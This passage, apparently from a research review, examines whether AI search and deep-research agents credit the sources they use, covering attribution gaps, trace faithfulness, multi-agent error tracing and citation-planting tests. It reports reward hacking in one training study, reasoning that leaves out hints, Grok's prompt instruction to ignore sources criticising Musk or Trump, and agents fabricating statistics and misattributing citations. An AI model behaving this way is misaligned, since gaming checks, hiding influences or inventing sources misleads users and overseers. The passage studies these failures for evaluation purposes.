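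The study defines the attribution gap as the number of relevant sites visited minus the number of distinct sites cited. Strauss and colleagues treated every page in the log as relevant, assuming that the provider had already filtered out the rest, and discarded citations to pages that were not in the log. The gap is therefore the number of logged pages that the answer doesn't cite.

| | GPT-4o (OpenAI) | Gemini (Google) | Sonar (Perplexity) |
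|---|---|---|---|
| Answers | 5,272 | 2,394 | 6,263 |
| Median sites visited | 2 | 4 | 10 |
| Median sites cited | 2 | 0 | 5 |
| Median gap | 0 | 4 | 5 |
| Answers with no logged visit | 24% | 34% | 2% |
| Answers with no citation | 25% | 92% | 11% |

(The paper's abstract says that Sonar cites only three to four pages, which doesn't match the median of five.)

Across all models, 15.6% of answers had no logged visit and 30% had no citation. An answer with no visit has a gap of zero, the same as an answer that cites everything it read. A small gap can therefore mean careful citation or an answer written entirely from memory.

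Strauss and colleagues doubt GPT-4o's exemplary result in the table. They suspect that OpenAI trimmed the log to little more than the pages the answer cited. About 7% of GPT-4o's citations led to pages that were not in its log, and in limited testing OpenAI's own search interface showed far more visits. They acknowledge that the model may have cited some of those missing pages from memory. Even so, a gap of zero can't show that GPT-4o credited the pages it read if the log may be incomplete.

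Users of Google's own products may have seen more citations than Gemini's 92% suggests. The study counted only references within the text of the answers delivered to developers, not sources that the system returned alongside that text.

The three groups also answered different mixes of questions and visited different numbers of pages. To allow for this, Strauss and colleagues fitted a statistical model in two stages, first estimating the chance that an answer has any gap and then the size of the gap when there is one:

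expected gap = P(gap > 0) × E[gap | gap > 0]

For a standard case, a current-affairs question with five pages in the log and an answer of 2,089 characters, the expected number of uncited pages was 0.18 for GPT-4o, 3.04 for Gemini and 3.12 for Sonar. Although the Gemini and Sonar figures are similar, Sonar was more likely to leave at least one page uncited (99.3% against 70.3%). These figures imply that when there were uncited pages, Sonar typically left about 3.1 of the five uncited and Gemini about 4.3.

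Strauss and colleagues gave each question to two models, so they could also compare how citations increased when one model visited more pages than the other. Ten extra pages were associated with about two to four and a half extra citations, depending on the model. Both the lowest and highest figures came from versions of Perplexity's Sonar, with the highest from a reasoning version. They conclude that design choices, rather than technical limits, determine how much a system cites. That seems plausible, since versions from one company differed more than the companies' averages did.

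These measurements are from 2025 systems, and OpenAI shut down its preview GPT-4o search models in July 2026. In the newer conversations that Amani and colleagues studied, ChatGPT left roughly 37 addresses per prompt uncited, whereas Strauss and colleagues found a median gap of zero for GPT-4o. ChatGPT may have changed between the two studies, but the researchers also counted different things. Amani and colleagues counted everything the search returned, while Strauss and colleagues had only the pages that OpenAI chose to log, so an attribution gap means little without knowing what the log contains.

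Even with a complete log, the gap between the pages the model read and the pages it cited doesn't measure how much the report relied on uncited pages. The model might have read an uncited page and rejected it, found nothing there that a cited page lacked, or used it to decide what to search for next. Removing the uncited pages and running the research again can help distinguish these cases.

### Three tests of a search agent's reasoning

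The reasoning text might also separate them, if it shows what the model did with each page. *Beyond Correctness* (Zhou, Feng and colleagues, 2025) tested this on three families of small open search agents, Search-R1, ReSearch and DeSA. Their developers trained them by reinforcement learning, in which the model tries many solutions and a reward strengthens the successful ones. The reward depended mainly on whether the final answer was correct. The agent repeatedly writes a thought, sends a query and receives text until it answers, and every step is visible in full.

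Zhou and colleagues check three links in this chain:

1. **From thought to search.** The query should follow from a need for information in the thought before it. If the agent writes that it needs the number of workplaces in the Icelandic trial, a query about the trial's size passes and one about Iceland's population fails.
2. **From retrieved text to thought.** The next thought should use what the search found. It fails if it ignores or contradicts the retrieved text, or adds claims that the text doesn't support.
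3. **From thought to answer.** The last thought should support the final answer. Since the answers in these tests are short, a program checks whether the words of the answer appear in the thought.

A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, judged the first two. The table gives results for HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from multiple documents.

| Agent | Correct answers | Search follows from thought | Thought uses retrieved text | Answer appears in last thought |
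|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search-R1 | 43.3% | 81.7% | 56.4% | 77.4% |
| Search-R1 with format reward | 43.6% | 82.7% | 23.6% | 12.2% |
| ReSearch (base version) | 40.6% | 80.8% | 58.6% | 91.2% |
| DeSA (7B version) | 42.4% | 25.6% | 16.0% | 48.5% |

Even the best agent failed to use the retrieved text properly in about four out of ten thoughts. DeSA clearly did not do well on the link from thought to search on these questions, although Zhou and colleagues write that all the agents did.

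The agents answered similar shares of the questions correctly despite these differences. The second version of Search-R1, for example, was trained with an added reward for correctly formatted output. Zhou and colleagues read its traces and found that it often issued its next query without discussing the documents it had just retrieved. It tended to keep searching until it reached the limit and had to answer, yet it answered correctly about as often as the original version.

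Memory alone probably doesn't explain that. Zhou and colleagues list comparison results in which a model answering directly, without search, got 18.3% of the HotpotQA questions right. Some of the difference may come from training, but the retrieved pages very likely contributed to many of the other correct answers. The agent seems to have used those pages without recording it, so a reader looking for sources in its thoughts would have missed them.

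Zhou and colleagues then retrained Search-R1 with an extra reward for thoughts that use the retrieved text. Averaged over seven question sets, the share of such thoughts rose from 60.8% to 69.7%, and the share of correct answers from 43.1% to 44.7%. Baseline scores vary somewhat between the paper's experiments, partly because the later ones used a different judge. The results suggest that developers can train agents to leave more informative traces without losing accuracy.

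The same model supplied the reward and did the scoring. Although it agreed with one researcher's labels on 91 of 100 examples, the agent could still have learned to write what that model accepts. Something like this happened when the extra reward applied from the start of training. The score rose further, to 76.6%, while correct answers dropped back to 43.3%. Zhou and colleagues call this reward hacking, meaning that the agent learned to raise the score without doing the task better.

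Like citation checks, all three tests compare one text with another, so a thought can pass even if the model already had the answer in memory. The agents were also small, searched a 2018 copy of Wikipedia and gave short answers, so the percentages may be quite different for a commercial system writing a long report.

### What written reasoning leaves out

To find out whether reasoning omits a real influence, researchers need to know what the influence was. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) used hints as the known influence. They gave a model a multiple-choice question, then the same question with a hint pointing to one of the options. One kind of hint was a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a certain answer. Another was an answer hidden in the data attached to the question.

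If the model switched to the hinted option, the hint had probably caused the switch. The researchers then checked whether the reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of these cases on average, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. Both models displayed their full reasoning at the time, so summarizing can't explain the omissions.

A page read during a research run resembles the professor's remark. A model might adopt a blog post's conclusion, then write reasoning that appears to derive it from official statistics. A reader of the trace would credit the statistics. The 25% and 39% probably don't carry over to deep research, though, because the questions were multiple-choice, the models are now old, and a research agent needs notes on what it has found for later steps.

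There is also a good case that written reasoning is often informative. In *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, argued that a model can easily leave a simple hint out of its reasoning because it can use the hint without working anything out in writing. When METR gave models hints that took real work to exploit, the reasoning almost always showed the models using them.

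If this holds for research agents, a trace should be most informative about conclusions that take several steps, such as a comparison of results from six evaluations, and least informative about a single figure that the model can copy from a search snippet without comment. Citation checks have roughly the opposite strengths, so the two complement each other. But the argument applies to the full reasoning, and a summary of a long comparison may omit the steps that identify the sources.

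Reasoning can also reveal reliance on memory. In one session that Konitzny recorded, the agent wrote that it had found nothing specific to cite on a site and would rely on general knowledge. A reader would not learn this from the finished report. Konitzny cautions that these remarks show the model's stated logic but don't prove what drove its behaviour.

On this evidence, an explicit mention of a source deserves more weight than the lack of one, especially where the log confirms it. If the agent attributes a figure to the ministry page in its reasoning, and the log shows that it opened that page shortly before, the attribution is credible, though the agent could have seen the figure elsewhere first. If the agent opened the page only after writing the figure in its notes, the figure can't have come from that page unless an earlier search had already returned the relevant extract.

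### Two cases from Grok

A model's written reasoning can reveal instructions that affect which sources it uses. In February 2025, users asked xAI's Grok 3 who spread the most misinformation on the social network X. The displayed reasoning referred to an instruction to ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk or Donald Trump spreading misinformation. Musk controls both X and xAI. Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder who led its engineering, confirmed that an employee had added the instruction to the system prompt, the standing instructions a company gives its model. He said the employee had done so without approval and that xAI had reversed the change.

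Checking Grok's citations could not have uncovered the instruction, because an ignored article leaves no citation to check. The displayed reasoning was not conclusive by itself, since models sometimes invent instructions when they describe their own setup, but Babuschkin confirmed that the instruction was real. It remained unclear which articles it had excluded and how often it had changed an answer. Finding out would have required running the same questions many times with and without the instruction.

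The second case came in July, days after the launch of Grok 4, when users noticed that the model looked up Musk's opinions before answering questions on disputed subjects. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, reproduced this in a new conversation. He asked Grok for a one-word answer on whom it supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians. The log showed that Grok searched X for Musk's posts about the conflict, and it answered "Israel".

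The search was a recorded action, so it almost certainly took place, but its cause was less obvious. Willison examined the system prompt and found no instruction to consult Musk. He guessed that the model linked itself to xAI and xAI to its owner, Musk, and so looked for Musk's view when someone asked for its own. When he asked whom "one" should support, rather than whom the model supported, it didn't search for Musk's posts. xAI later gave much the same explanation, saying that the model reasoned that as an AI it had no opinion, then searched for what xAI or Musk had said to align itself with the company. xAI changed the system prompt in response.

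None of this shows that Musk's posts determined the answer. The model might have answered "Israel" without them, from memory or from other pages it found. Willison also noted a report of another run in which Grok searched for its own earlier statements and answered "Palestine". That suggests the choice of sources may have mattered, but the two runs could have differed by chance. A proper test would have removed Musk's posts from the search results and repeated the question many times, but outsiders could not control what Grok's search returned.

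## Tracing errors through the recorded steps of the research

Suppose the finished report on the four-day week says that sick leave fell by a third and cites the official evaluation, which contains no such figure. An agent may have misread the evaluation, attached the wrong link to a figure from a news story, or made the figure up. Each of these errors needs a different fix, and a developer can use the full trace to find out which one occurred.

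### How facts and citations come apart

Information can get lost each time an agent condenses its findings for the next one. If a researcher's note leaves out that sick leave fell only among office workers, the orchestrator can't restore that detail. If the note gives the figure without a link, the orchestrator has to drop the figure or print it without a source. Information can also get lost within a single agent, when the software trims or summarises its long history, and between rounds of editing.

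Citation numbers can also point to the wrong thing. Hirsch and colleagues found MS-Agent reports that cited the numbers of an internal agent's notes instead of those of source documents.

They also describe chains in which an error reached the final report. In one, a searcher made up a claim, and the researcher and the orchestrator passed it on accurately. In another, the researcher made up the claim, and the orchestrator restated it more generally and kept the citations. Elsewhere, agents copied statistics word for word from one another, along with a citation that had never supported them. Comparing the orchestrator's text with its notes would have revealed no error in the first chain, and probably none in the others.

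Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *From Fluent to Verifiable*, trace some bad citations to an earlier step, the search. Many retrieval systems turn each text into a list of numbers and rank texts by how closely their lists match the query's. A paper showing that shorter weeks reduce sick leave shares most of its vocabulary with a paper showing the opposite, so both rank high for either claim. Rasheed and colleagues argue that such a measure cannot represent support or contradiction, and that more training won't change this. That seems right about the ranking, but it is less convincing as an explanation of the finished citations, because a model reads at least part of the retrieved text before citing it and can often tell the two papers apart.

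### Testing a sentence against one agent's inputs

The method that Hirsch and colleagues propose takes one agent at a time and asks whether each sentence it wrote follows from what it received. This is a much smaller job than comparing the sentence with hundreds of full web pages. A language model, GPT-5 mini, makes the judgements:

1. The judge copies out every passage in the agent's inputs that supports the sentence, including redundant ones. If the passages together don't fully support it, the error is a *hallucination*.
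2. The judge works out which citations belong to each passage and sets aside the passages that have none. If the remaining ones no longer support the sentence, the error is *uncited input reliance*.
3. The judge identifies the sentence's own citations. If there are none, the error is *uncited output*.
4. The judge keeps only the passages whose citations all appear in the sentence. If these no longer support it, the error is *insufficient citations*. Otherwise the sentence passes.

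Suppose the orchestrator has received two notes. Note A states that sick leave fell by a third among office workers and cites a news story. Note B states that sick leave fell in most workplaces and cites no source.

| What the orchestrator writes | What it cites | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Sick leave fell by half | news story | hallucination |
| Sick leave fell in most workplaces | news story | uncited input reliance |
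| Sick leave fell by a third among office workers | nothing | uncited output |
| Sick leave fell by a third among office workers | ministry page | insufficient citations |
| Sick leave fell by a third among office workers | news story | no error |

Some agents copy extracts from a page instead of writing their own sentences. For these extracts, the judge checks only whether the whole page supports them, because a copied sentence can mislead out of context.

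The test does not check whether the agent's inputs are correct. If note A is wrong, an orchestrator that repeats it still passes, because the error came from an earlier step. *AgenticFinBench* (2026), a benchmark for financial agents, likewise counts a claim as grounded if it repeats a tool's wrong output, and checks whether the claim is true in a separate stage.

To find where an error in the report began, the procedure starts with a sentence that its cited pages don't support and tests the orchestrator first. If the orchestrator made a mistake, the procedure attributes the error to it and stops. Otherwise, the test has found cited passages that support the sentence, so the procedure repeats the test on the agent that wrote each passage. It continues until it finds a mistake or reaches an original page.

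Hirsch and colleagues take the page texts from the trace instead of downloading them again, which avoids the paywalls and later page changes that affect checks made from the finished report. They also use the log to discard citations to addresses that the system never retrieved.

To test the automatic verdicts, graduate students labelled 50 sentences from AI-Q, Nvidia's open-source system. Two students judged each sentence and a third settled disagreements. The automatic verdict matched their final label exactly in 76% of cases, with a kappa of 0.62. The students' kappa with each other before arbitration was 0.71, so the task is hard for people too. The step that finds supporting passages matched the students' judgments on 75% of the relevant sentences. Such mistakes add up when a search passes through several agents. If two moves in a row were each right 75% of the time, independently of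 each other, both would be right about 56% of the time.

### Results for three open systems

Hirsch and colleagues applied the method to AI-Q, MS-Agent and TrajectoryKit, the three highest-ranked open-source systems on DeepResearch Bench in May 2026. They used 20 of the benchmark's tasks. Citation recall was 58.7% for AI-Q, 28.5% for MS-Agent and 7.1% for TrajectoryKit.

They then measured how often each agent made a mistake in a sample of its output, usually between 110 and 200 items, and what share of the errors in the final reports came from that agent.

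| System | Agent | Mistakes in sampled output | Share of final-report errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-Q | Orchestrator | 30.9% | 84.7% |
| | Planner | 22.0% | none |
| | Researcher | 70.8% | 14.8% |
| | Searcher, summaries | 62.0% | 0.4% |
| | Searcher, extracts | 3.8% | none |
| MS-Agent | Orchestrator | 16.8% | 52.6% |
| | Reporter (drafts chapters) | 61.6% | 47.4% |
| | Researcher | 46.6% | none |
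| | Searcher, summaries | 0.9% | none |
| | Searcher, extracts | 6.4% | none |
| TrajectoryKit | Orchestrator | 92.5% | 100% |
| | Researcher | 50.0% | none |
| | Searcher, summaries | 14.9% | none |

Agents that handled one document at a time made by far the fewest mistakes. AI-Q's searcher also writes summaries that cover all the documents a query returned, and these were wrong 62% of the time. Many errors therefore seem to start when agents merge several sources. Onweller and colleagues likewise suspected that sources were being mixed up when citation scores fell with more searching.

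The type of mistake changed from one stage to the next. In AI-Q, 79% of the researcher's mistakes were hallucinations, compared with 31% of the orchestrator's. None of the sampled mistakes by MS-Agent's orchestrator was a hallucination. Hirsch and colleagues attribute this to the models, since AI-Q and MS-Agent both give the orchestrator a stronger model than the agents that do the searching. TrajectoryKit uses one small model throughout, and it hallucinated at every stage. This is a reasonable explanation of the results from three systems, but, as Hirsch and colleagues acknowledge, nobody has yet tested it by running the same system with the models swapped.

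TrajectoryKit typically failed by inventing a precise statistic and citing a page that doesn't contain it. About 95% of the errors in its final reports were hallucinations. Its score for overall report quality was still close to MS-Agent's, so someone choosing between the two on that score would not have noticed the hallucinations.

### Why an agent with a low error rate can cause most final errors

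AI-Q's researcher was wrong more than twice as often as its orchestrator, yet the procedure attributed 200 errors in the final reports to the orchestrator and only 35 to the researcher. The main reason is that much of what the researcher writes never reaches the final report. For example, the researcher might write 1,000 sentences of notes, 700 of them faulty, and the orchestrator might carry 20 of the faulty ones into the report. If the orchestrator also adds 200 sentences of its own and gets 60 wrong, it accounts for 60 of the report's 80 errors.

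The rules for assigning blame also raise the figure. The search runs backwards from the report and stops at the first mistake. If the researcher invented a number and the orchestrator then lost its citation, the procedure blames the orchestrator and never examines the researcher. It also blames the orchestrator for using a note the researcher left uncited, because under these rules the orchestrator should have left the note out. The 84.7% is therefore the share of errors the procedure attributed to the orchestrator, and some of those sentences may also have had mistakes at earlier steps.

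Hirsch and colleagues tried two small changes to AI-Q. The first replaced the researcher's notes with the searcher's extracts from the pages the notes cited, so the orchestrator read the system's most reliable material instead of its least reliable. The second added one line to the orchestrator's instructions, telling it not to use information without a citation.

They tested the changes on 50 tasks. Recall rose from 64.5% with the unmodified system to 69.7% with the extracts and 69.6% with the instruction. Precision rose from 87.6% to 94.1% with the extracts and 91.0% with the instruction, and report quality hardly changed. The standard errors on recall are between 3 and 4 points, so the five-point gains could be partly due to chance. Both gains are measured against the same baseline, so the fact that both changes helped is weaker confirmation than it looks.

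After the added instruction, the orchestrator's share of final errors fell from 84.7% to 77.0%, and the researcher's share rose to 23.0%. This is consistent with the orchestrator citing more carefully. But an instruction to use only cited information might also lead a model to find citations for things it would have written anyway, which would raise recall too.

### Rebuilding the trace of a commercial system

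Traces are available directly from open systems. For commercial systems, Zhan, Fan and colleagues (2026) worked from what the products display in a browser (*Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?*). They wrote programs to extract the displayed reasoning and web addresses, used language models to sort these into repeated rounds of planning, searching and summarising, and checked the result by hand against the original page. They then split each trace into single actions and single claims.

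A trace rebuilt this way can include only what the interface displays, and companies show summaries of the reasoning. Zhan and colleagues call their traces "observable proxies". Grok's interface showed no planning steps, so they could not score its plans.

They sort the failures into four categories. A *grounding* failure is a claim that the retrieved text doesn't support. The evaluator first compares a claim in the report with its cited pages and, if they don't support it, with everything the system retrieved. If another retrieved page supports the claim, the citation is a misattribution. If none does, the claim counts as fabricated. Misattribution is more useful for tracing sources because it points to a page that could be the real source. "Fabricated" is too harsh for some of the other claims, since it would include true facts from the model's memory and claims from pages that the display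 left out.

An *intent* failure is a plan that departs from the request or omits one of its conditions, such as a limit to European trials. *Propagation* occurs when a later action relies on an earlier false claim, such as a search for press coverage of a trial that never took place.

The remaining category, *noise-induced* failure, covers relevant evidence that the system found and left unused. To measure it, Zhan and colleagues group similar passages into clusters and rank the clusters by relevance to the question. Each ignored cluster receives a penalty:

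penalty = (size of the cluster × number of lower-ranked clusters that the system used) / rank of the cluster

If the system ignores a cluster of six passages ranked second for relevance but uses three less relevant clusters, the penalty is 6 × 3 / 2 = 9. Dividing the sum of the penalties by the worst possible sum gives a score between 0 and 1.

DeepHalluBench, the resulting benchmark, has 100 tasks. The table shows the results for six systems.

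| System | Fabricated claims | Misattributed claims | Neglected evidence (0–1) | Actions that strayed from the request | Conditions missed | Actions built on earlier errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 11.0% | 11.0% | 0.28 | 0.4% | 18.8% | 1.1% |
| OpenAI | 14.6% | 7.5% | 0.31 | 3.9% | 4.2% | 0.6% |
| Perplexity | 9.8% | 12.2% | 0.39 | 3.1% | 18.4% | 0.2% |
| Qwen | 11.5% | 11.4% | 0.24 | 1.9% | 10.5% | 1.8% |
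| Grok | 15.1% | 12.6% | 0.48 | – | – | – |
| Salesforce (open-source) | 10.6% | 21.4% | 0.10 | 2.2% | 28.5% | 0.9% |

No system did best throughout. Salesforce's system left the least evidence unused, perhaps because it retrieved less, but it attached about one claim in five to the wrong page.

These rates don't measure how often errors occur in ordinary use, because Zhan and colleagues chose the tasks to provoke errors. They ran two other open-source systems on a large pool of questions and kept the 75 with the highest error scores. They also added 25 questions they had altered so that no correct answer existed. The same evaluator was used for selection and final scoring, so questions on which it tends to produce false alarms were more likely to be selected.

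Some evidence suggests that the evaluator works. Its claim-checking part was right 95.2% of the time on one standard fact-checking test and 87.3% on another. Two annotators also labelled about 8,800 actions and claims from 20 traces, with good agreement (a kappa of 0.83). Zhan and colleagues used those labels to correct the evaluator over three rounds, so its good performance on the same traces is weaker evidence than a test on fresh ones would have been.

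The paper describes a "domino effect" in which early errors cause later ones. In Gemini and OpenAI's system, more than 57% of the errors that led to others occurred in the first third of the run. This is consistent with the last column of the table, where fewer than 2% of actions built on an earlier error, because that column covers only actions. The domino analysis also links one false claim to another when the first implies the second. Such a link can connect two occurrences of the same falsehood even if the first didn't cause the second.

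On short-answer questions, the commercial systems often fabricated the final answer even when the evaluator had found no errors in the earlier steps. Salesforce's system tended to decline to answer in that situation, and it declined 80% of all short-answer questions.

### Evidence that comes early or often

The same traces suggest which retrieved passages a system is likely to use. Zhan and colleagues found that the number of passages used dropped sharply later in a run. The neglect score also tended to rise then, even when the passages found late were more relevant to the question. They call this an anchor effect and suggest that systems settle too soon on their first findings.

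If this is right, the order of the searches affects what a report relies on. In the four-day-week example, a newspaper's summary found in the first minute might shape the conclusion more than the official evaluation found in the tenth. But part of the pattern has a more innocent explanation. Late in a run, many passages repeat what the system has already found, and a careful human researcher would also take fewer notes from them.

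Repetition also seemed to matter. Among the most relevant quarter of clusters in each trace, systems ignored 83.6% of the small ones and 74.4% of the large ones. The gap appeared in all six systems and ranged from 6 to 12 percentage points, though the large clusters were only slightly more relevant. Zhan and colleagues conclude that the systems are more likely to use information that many passages repeat.

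The definition of use could produce some of this gap by itself. A cluster counts as used if the system used any of its passages, so a larger cluster is more likely to count. If a system picked 5% of passages at random, it would use about 10% of clusters with two passages and about 40% of clusters with ten. A stronger test would compare the chance that a system uses an individual passage when there are others like it and when there are not.

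A preference for repeated information would be dangerous when the repetitions are copies. Ten news stories that all take a figure from one press release form a large cluster, but they add no evidence beyond the press release. *LaunderBench* (2026) tests a related problem. It gives an agent search results that show which other result each one cites, then classifies the agent's answer by whether it presents a value as established fact, hedges it, or points out that the value rests on a single unverified source.

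### Keeping each fact linked to its source

If many errors enter during writing, changing only the writing stage should remove a good part of them. Wu (2026) tried this in *Redesigning and Auditing Deep Research Writing for Faithful Reports* and measured the result with a new audit called ClaimProbe, which splits a report into claims and compares them with the evidence the system retrieved. The audit measures hallucination, misattribution, how tidy the citations are, and how many of the necessary facts the report includes.

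The last measure detects omissions, which a test of individual sentences can't find. A report might cite the Icelandic evaluation accurately for every claim it makes but leave out that the evaluation excluded hospitals. Wu found that strong systems can omit key evidence and misattribute claims while their scores on general quality criteria stay the same. Similarly, TrajectoryKit's quality score didn't reflect its invented statistics.

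ClaimWriter, Wu's replacement for the writing stage, extracts facts from the sources, arranges them under an outline based on the user's question, and drafts each section from claims still linked to their sources. In three existing deep-research systems, changing only the writer cut hallucination by a factor of 2.6 to 4.5. The reports included 1.2 to 1.7 times as many of the necessary facts, and overall quality stayed about the same. This fits what Hirsch and colleagues found at the orchestrator. It is also better evidence that the writing stage causes errors than a count of the errors attributed to that stage, because it comes from changing the systems.

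The links also help when a source changes. If the publisher corrected the Icelandic evaluation, ClaimWriter could update the affected facts and revise the passages that used them. It carried a higher share of changed facts into the revised text than the other updating methods it was compared with, and was more cost-effective.

*ScientistOne* (2026), a system that runs experiments and writes papers about them, works in a similar order. Before it writes any prose, it produces a plain account of the research, with each factual claim tagged with the log line, score or reference behind it. A later step checks the draft against those tags. This makes post-rationalization less likely but can't rule it out, since the step that extracts the facts could still fill in a detail from memory.

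Wording can also reintroduce errors. A hand audit of papers written by *ScientistCrew* (2026), another paper-writing system, found that overreach was the problem that remained after all the automatic checks. A sentence linked to a well-supported claim looks safe even when it says more than the claim does. For example, a writer can turn "output held steady in most of the 40 workplaces" into "shorter weeks do not harm productivity" and leave the link intact.

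### Recording how a source supports a claim

Rasheed and colleagues want systems to keep such links as a permanent part of the record. They propose claim-level auditability because, they argue, ordinary logs show what an agent did but not how a particular source bears on a particular claim.

One example is The AI Scientist, a system from the company Sakana that carries out machine-learning research. One of its tasks was to reduce the computing needed to train a model without losing accuracy. Its new method was more accurate, but needed 23% more computation and 18% more time. The paper that the system wrote still claimed improved efficiency. Independent evaluators found the error by reading through code and logs for hours, which Rasheed and colleagues compare to the effort of doing the research. The logs did contain enough to expose the error, but few readers would spend that long checking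 them.

The proposed record is a graph, meaning a set of points joined by labelled links. Each point is a source (with its address, an extract and a time), a step of reasoning, or a claim in the report. Each link's label shows whether one point supports, contradicts or refines another, or is a prerequisite for it. Supporting links also have a strength between 0 and 1. A reader could select a claim and see everything that leads to it, including any sources that contradict it.

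Four measures describe how good the record is:

- Provenance coverage is the share of claims with a complete path back to a source.
- Provenance soundness is the share of citations whose source supports the claim strongly enough to pass a set threshold. It closely resembles citation precision.
- Contradiction transparency is the share of conflicts between sources that the system reports.
- Audit effort is the average time in minutes that an expert needs to verify a claim.

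Contradiction transparency is the most useful addition, because a report can have perfect citations and still leave out the fact that half of its sources disagreed. It is also the hardest to calculate, since someone first has to find all the conflicts.

Rasheed and colleagues illustrate the proposal with a made-up example instead of an experiment. In the example, four sources lead to three claims about retrieval-augmented generation. A system that hides its reasoning scores 0.33 for coverage, 0.25 for soundness and 0 for transparency, while one that keeps a graph scores 1.0 on all three. These scores show how the measures work, but they are not evidence that real systems would improve this much.

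Results from a real project suggest that a complete set of links can show little about how well claims are supported. *Auditable AI-Assisted Research Writing* (2026) kept a register of 167 claims, each with at least one piece of evidence attached. An independent audit of 30 of them judged the evidence sufficient for only 10. The register was also incomplete. A program found 398 sentences that looked like claims, and 247 of them had no entry. Coverage was therefore 100% of the registered claims but only about 38% of the sentences the program found.

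A more detailed record might help an auditor see why a link is inadequate. *Artifact-centered Claim-aware Observability for Autonomous Scientific Agents* (2026) describes a format that can record which value an agent read, what it compared the value with, and why the result supports or weakens the claim. The format stores the claim, the evidence and the outcome of the check separately, so the claim can be withdrawn after a later check without rewriting the history, but it does not guarantee that a claim is true.

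All this takes computing time and storage. Rasheed and colleagues answer the storage objection by pointing to research in which agents with graph-shaped memories solved tasks more cheaply than agents without them. But those graphs helped the agents do the task, whereas an audit record is extra work for the benefit of a later reader. On delay, they argue that a short check saves the much longer work of cleaning up after a false report, and that automated checks on a graph take milliseconds per claim. Looking up whether a path exists may well be that fast, but judging whether a page supports a claim usually takes a call to a language model. Finding contradictions also means comparing sources with each other, and 50 sources make 1,225 pairs.

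A full record of the research steps is probably more than anyone needs for a casual question about the four-day week. It is much easier to justify for a medical guideline or a legal opinion, where an expert would otherwise spend hours reconstructing the argument. Keeping the full record only for a report's main conclusions could avoid most of the overhead. The case for keeping these records depends on how many minutes they save an expert, which has not yet been measured.

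### Supporting text and actual use

Each of these methods looks for text that supports a sentence. When Hirsch and colleagues' procedure traces a sentence to note A, it shows that note A was among the orchestrator's inputs and contains the claim. As with a correct citation, the model may still have written the sentence from memory or from another note that contains the same claim. The students who validated the method also judged support, so their agreement doesn't show which source the model used.

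Zhan and colleagues' results on early and repeated evidence depend on the same substitution. They count a passage as used if the evaluator picked it as evidence for one of the system's claims. A passage that redirected the search but matches no claim, like the blog post that led to the Icelandic trial, counts as ignored.

The proposed graphs have the same problem. The strength of a link measures how well the source supports the claim, not how much the source influenced the model. The reasoning steps would have to come from the model's account, and models can leave influences out of what they write, as Chen, Benton and colleagues showed in their experiments with hints.

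Still, a trace can sometimes make reliance very likely. Suppose a figure first appeared last week, after the model's training ended, and only one note contains it. If a sentence in the report repeats that figure to the decimal place, the figure can't have come from training and is unlikely to be a guess, so it almost certainly came from that note. When a well-known fact appears in a dozen notes, the trace can't show which of them, if any, the model used. An investigator then has to change the notes given to the model and see whether the sentence changes.

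## Planting text to test whether a citation reflects use

Some experiments change the pages a model receives and check whether its citations change, rather than its wording. If an investigator adds irrelevant text and the answer stays the same, the citations should stay the same too. Wallat and colleagues require this of a faithful citation, meaning one to a page the model really used. To test it, they copy a few words of the model's answer into a page that it didn't cite for those words, then ask the question again.

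### Moving a citation with four words

Khan and Bhuyan give an example from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model. They gave it five numbered Wikipedia passages and asked who plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight*. The test then had three steps:

1. The model answered that Heath Ledger plays the Joker. It cited passage 1, from the article on Ledger, which says so. The instructions required exactly one citation per sentence.
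2. A program copied four words of that sentence, "Heath Ledger plays the", to the end of passage 4. This passage summarises the plot of a Batman cartoon and mentions neither Ledger nor the film.
3. The same model received the same question and instructions, with the altered passage 4. It gave the same answer but now cited passage 4.

Adding four words to passage 4 was enough to move the citation, even though the Ledger article was still there and still supported the answer.

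To keep the choice mechanical, the program always takes the four consecutive words with the most characters. The second answer may use different wording, so the program looks for the sentence that shares the most words with the original. It accepts the match if the shared words make up at least 30% of the distinct words in the two sentences. The citation counts as moved only if that sentence cites the altered passage.

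### The original experiment

Wallat and colleagues first ran the test in 2024 on Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere trained to answer from documents and cite them. The questions came from Natural Questions, a collection of real user questions with answers in Wikipedia, and the model received five passages for each. The researchers planted the copied text, usually a short phrase such as "Emperor penguin", in three kinds of passage.

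| Where the words went | Cases | Second answer repeated the statement | Model cited the planted passage | Share of repeated statements | Share of all cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random passage, retrieved for another question | 1,344 | 936 | 116 | 12% | 9% |
| Relevant passage that the answer hadn't cited | 702 | 476 | 273 | 57% | 39% |
| Passage that the answer had cited for something else | 829 | 525 | 290 | 55% | 35% |

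Wallat and colleagues report the rates of 12%, 57% and 55%, which cover only the cases where the second answer repeated the original statement. They discarded the other 30 to 37% of cases because a citation for a different statement would not be comparable. The last column shows the rates if those cases count as citations that didn't move.

The claim in the paper's abstract that up to 57% of citations lack faithfulness overstates the result. The 57% is how often the model cited a passage the researchers had tampered with, in the condition where this happened most. It is not the share of the model's ordinary citations that were unfaithful.

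The original citations also often stayed in place, because Command R+ can cite several passages for one statement and cited about three on average. Asked who played Apollo Creed in *Rocky*, it answered Carl Weathers and cited two passages. The researchers then added the words "Carl Weathers" to a text about Richard Nixon's 1974 State of the Union address. When asked again, the model cited the same two passages and the Nixon text. The Nixon citation was bad, but the other two may have been faithful.

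### Subtracting the citations that would have happened anyway

A raw rate credits the planted words with every citation of the altered passage, including any that the model would have made without them. Khan and Bhuyan therefore add a control, in which the model receives the same passages without the planted words. They subtract one rate from the other:

attributable rate = P(model cites the passage | words planted) − P(model cites the passage | no words planted)

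The control rate is zero by construction when the program picked a retrieved passage that the answer hadn't cited for this sentence. Removing the planted words restores the original input, and the model always chose the most probable next word, so it would produce the original answer again, without that citation.

To plant text in a random passage, the investigator both adds the text and swaps in a passage from another question. That passage might attract a citation even without the planted text. Khan and Bhuyan ran a control for this and found that it almost never happened (17 of 7,625 cases, or 0.2%).

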